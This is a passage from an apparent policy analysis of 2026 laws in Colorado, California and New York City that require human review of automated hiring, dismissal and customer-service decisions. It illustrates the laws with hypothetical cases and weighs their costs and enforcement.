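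Organisations only have to provide this review "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase that could excuse a great deal. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed rules to clarify both what makes a review meaningful and when it is commercially reasonable. As Duane Morris describes them, the proposed rules include these requirements:

- The reviewer did not make the original decision and, where feasible, does not work under the person who did.
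- The reviewer does not use automated decision-making technology, and the organisation protects them from pressure and retaliation.
- The organisation answers within 45 days and gives reasons specific to the evidence, instead of repeating the system's general logic.
- Where possible, the organisation suspends the adverse decision until the review is over.

Under the proposed rules, an organisation that declines to review a decision would have to prove that a review was not commercially reasonable. The relevant factors include the harm to the person, the cost, the size of the organisation and whether anyone can still reverse the decision. If a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, the rules presume that a review is reasonable unless the organisation shows that it was technically or financially impossible, or could not change the outcome.

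That last excuse makes sense if the purpose of a review is to correct wrong decisions, but it gives little protection to people who want a hearing for its own sake.

The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September and accepted comments until at least 26 October. The Attorney General has until 1 January 2027 to adopt the final rules, which may differ from the August version.

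### A job applicant with a two-year gap

Suppose a company uses software to score applicants for a sales job and rejects one whose record shows two years without work. The record is wrong about the first year, when she worked for a firm missing from the software's data. She spent the second year looking after a sick parent. She wants the company to correct the mistake and overlook the second year.

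In California, her rights under the privacy rules depend on how the company has arranged its hiring.

| What the company does | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|
| A recruiter analyses each score and file and can overrule the software | Nothing under the rules on automated decisions |
| The software decides, and the company offers an opt-out | Ask beforehand for an assessment without it |
| The software decides, and the company offers a human appeal | Send evidence of the missing job to someone who can overturn the rejection |
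| The software decides, and the company relies on the hiring exception | Ask how the software reached its decision |

The opt-out helps only if she anticipates the problem, because she would have to use it before she knew that the software had missed a job. The human appeal suits her better, but if the company meets the conditions of the hiring exception, no person ever has to read her application.

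In Colorado she could ask for a correction and a human review in all four situations, if the score materially influenced the decision. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the company would have to describe the software's part in the decision. She could then send proof of the missing job, and the reviewer would have to consider it.

The company might object to the cost. Suppose it rejects 2,000 people, 500 of them ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour. That is 250 hours, or just over six weeks of full-time work for one recruiter, which barely fits within the proposed 45-day limit. A large employer would struggle to prove that this was unreasonable, but a shop with five employees might succeed. The company might also have hired somebody else by the time the review ended, unless it had held the job open.

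The year of caring is a different kind of problem, because the record is correct. A reviewer in either state could decide that the year has no bearing on her ability to sell, and overrule the software. That authority makes negotiation possible, but neither state's rules give her a right to it or require the company to make an exception for her.

### A dismissed warehouse worker

AB 1609 covers customers and SB 947 covers people who already have a job, so neither would help this applicant. SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, became law on 30 September 2026 and applies to public and private employers of any size. Before the governor signed it, the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney said in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that it would be the first such law in the United States.

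The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on an automated system. If an employer relies mainly on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the human cannot corroborate it or concludes it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

Suppose a warehouse uses software that counts how many items each worker packs and recommends dismissing the slowest. It picks out a man whose conveyor belt kept breaking down. The reviewer can check the recommendation in different ways:

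| What the reviewer checks | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| The packing data behind the recommendation | The worker was slow, so the output seems correct |
| The supervisor's account or the repair records | The belt was broken, so the output is misleading |

SB 947 allows the reviewer to use the data that produced the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". An employer could argue that the packing data are enough, even though checking the worker's figures against those same data would not reveal a broken belt. The act lists witness interviews among the things a reviewer may consider, but it does not require anyone to talk to the worker before dismissing him.

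He gets a written notice when the employer tells him of the dismissal. The notice must state that the employer relied mainly on software and that a human corroborated the output, and it must name a contact who can tell him more. He can also ask for a description of the data about him. But the act does not require the contact to have any power over the dismissal, and it provides no appeal to the employer.

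If he were dismissed in Colorado instead, he could ask for a human review afterwards, send in the repair records and get an answer from someone with authority to override the decision. California's law involves a person earlier, before a mistake has led to a dismissal, whereas Colorado's lets the worker contribute what he knows. An employer could do both by asking him about his low numbers before deciding.

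The Californian worker might be able to appeal under the privacy rules, which also apply to many employers. However, if a reviewer carefully analyses his case and can change the decision, the review would meet the rules' three-part test and the rules would not cover the dismissal. A worker whose reviewer lacked that authority might therefore have more rights under the privacy rules than one whose reviewer had it. Similarly, the fourth driver in the Uber case lost a right to information because a human had interviewed him or her.

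SB 947 does not cover drivers for companies such as Uber. As the bill moved through the legislature, lawmakers replaced "worker" with "employee" in many places and removed "deactivation" from the main provisions. An article in the National Law Review (2026) also notes a specific exclusion for gig workers. The privacy rules do cover independent contractors.

Enforcement is another weakness. Employees cannot sue for their lost wages, according to the National Law Review article. They can bring actions on the state's behalf for civil penalties of $500 per violation, or complain to the Labor Commissioner, who can order remedies such as reinstatement, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). But one provision favours workers. Once somebody shows that an employer used software to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not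 rely mainly on the software, or that it followed the rules.

### Fifteen minutes to reach an agent

AB 1609 comes closest to answering the complaint that there was nobody to talk to. When Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill, his office promised customers access to "a real human who can understand their situation and help solve the problem" in *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces Right to Human Customer Service Act* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support for the business. It does not require agents to understand the customer's situation, know how an automated system works or have authority to solve the problem.

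The original bill would have given companies five minutes to connect a customer to a person, which the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called too rigid. Under the final law, a company must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Someone who asks late on a Friday might not speak to a person until Monday. Once connected, the customer should not wait more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total.

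If the parent who missed a loan payment while a child was in hospital calls a large bank in California, they can soon explain the emergency to a human. The agent may be kind, pass the information to a loan officer or mention that the bank has a hardship scheme. But the agent may instead have to read out the refusal again. If the problem is a mistake in a credit agency's file, AB 1609 gives the parent no right to reach a person at the agency, because the law exempts credit reporting agencies.

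Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609 directly, with penalties of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. According to an article in the National Law Review, customers might still sue under California's general law on unfair competition, using a breach of AB 1609 as evidence of an unlawful practice. A single $5,000 penalty would be small for a company with annual revenue of more than $500 million, but penalties could add up if courts treated each neglected customer as a separate violation.

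### What the person is there to do

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argues that lawmakers often require a human in the loop without deciding what that human is for. It lists nine roles that a person might have. The laws in California and Colorado do not use the paper's terms, so matching the laws to these roles takes some interpretation.

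| Role | What the person does | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches errors, bias or unusual circumstances | California's human appeal, SB 947 and Colorado's review |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons that make the decision more legitimate | The written reasons in Colorado's proposed rules |
| Dignitary | Protects the dignity of the person affected | California's opt-out |
| Friction | Slows the automated process down | SB 947's check before dismissal |
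| Stand-in | Serves as proof that something has been done | A superficial check under SB 947 |
| Interface | Helps people deal with the system | AB 1609's customer service agent |
| Warm body | Keeps a job for a human | AB 1609's customer service agent |

The other two roles are resilience, where a person takes over or stops a system that fails, and accountability, where a person bears the blame or legal responsibility. None of the four laws focuses on either role, although a named reviewer may become easier to blame.

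The California privacy rules let a business offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out. An opt-out lets people refuse to be judged by a machine at all, which protects their dignity even if the machine would have been accurate. With an appeal, the machine still judges everyone, and a person corrects some of its mistakes. This may satisfy an applicant who cares mainly about accuracy, but someone who finds it demeaning to be assessed by software loses the more useful of the two rights.

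Under SB 947, a reviewer who is meant to correct automated decisions could easily become a stand-in. The dismissed worker's notice has to confirm that a human corroborated the output, but it doesn't have to state what the human read or why they agreed. The confirmation could be worded the same way whether the reviewer confirmed the packing data in 30 seconds or spent an hour with the repair records. Colorado's proposed rules would make the difference easier to see by requiring organisations to keep a record of the evidence, the times of the review and the reviewer's written reasons.

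AB 1609's sponsor is the Communications Workers of America, a union with an interest in keeping customer service jobs. Protecting jobs and helping customers may both be good reasons for the law, but they can lead to different policies. Employing many agents with no discretion preserves jobs, but customers may get more help from a few agents who can give refunds.

### New York's proposal and the argument over cost

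New York City may go further than AB 1609 in some respects. On 20 October 2026, its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service that cover ordinary telephone menus and simple chatbots as well as AI (National Law Review, 2026). A business would have to let customers transfer to a human in a single step, such as a button or voice command, or provide an approved alternative when nobody was free or the queue was too long. If it did not, the city would presume that it was using a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice unless the business showed otherwise. Repeated violations could cost up to $3,500.

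The department scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, which was also the deadline for written comments. The proposal had no effective date, although the department's commissioner suggested in an opinion article that the city might act before the holiday shopping season.

Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that human agents will solve people's problems if they have to follow scripts or lack authority. He also warns that compliance costs could raise prices. Suppose 100 customers call a bank about a $40 fee charged during a family emergency. If the agents can only read out the bank's policy, the bank pays for 100 conversations and every customer still pays the fee. If the agents can waive fees of up to $50, some customers will avoid it. The city could regulate what agents can do, but that would interfere much more with how businesses set their terms.

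Levitin's objection is strongest for customers who want an exception, because a scripted agent can still help with simpler problems. A customer who does not understand a form, or who is dealing with a chatbot that keeps misreading a date, may need only someone who knows the system. Several people with false Robodebt debts needed this kind of help.

Businesses made more specific objections to AB 1609. CalChamber (2026), leading a coalition of business groups, called the time limits arbitrary and wanted companies to be able to use automated help before passing a customer to a human. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, quotes the industry group InternetWorks, which argued that the limits would push agents to hurry instead of solving problems. InternetWorks also feared that companies would replace useful AI assistants with help pages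 to avoid hiring more staff.

The legislature addressed some of these concerns. The final law accepts commercially reasonable efforts to comply, excludes services that offer a free option, and does not require companies without telephone support to add it. It also lets a chatbot answer first, as long as the customer has a simple way to ask for a human. The concern about hurried agents is harder to dismiss, because the law sets targets for waiting times but not for solving the customer's problem.

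Supporters reply that automated service already burdens customers by taking up their time. The unions behind AB 1609 described customers stuck in chatbot loops, and people losing hours of work over a simple appointment or a question about medication. In New York, consumer advocates and former regulators argued that automated systems can give people wrong information or obstruct refunds, cancellations and disputes. A company that saves money on staff by making customers wait has shifted some of the burden to them, but this does not show that the law's benefits exceed its costs.

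The evidence on whether people dislike dealing with AI is more mixed than the committee's staff suggested when they wrote that chatbots had become increasingly common, "and everybody hates them". The staff cite a 2024 company survey in which 81% of 594 consumers said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But only 16% of those willing to wait would do so for 11 minutes or more, so AB 1609's 15-minute limit is longer than most respondents said they would accept. Most of the Philippine job applicants who could choose their interviewer picked the AI.

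New York's proposal could eventually provide better evidence, because businesses would have to keep machine-readable records of these interactions for at least three years. If the records included the outcome, the city could compare how often customers got a refund or correction from the automated system with how often they got one after reaching a human. The comparison could be misleading, since people with harder problems are probably more likely to ask for a person.
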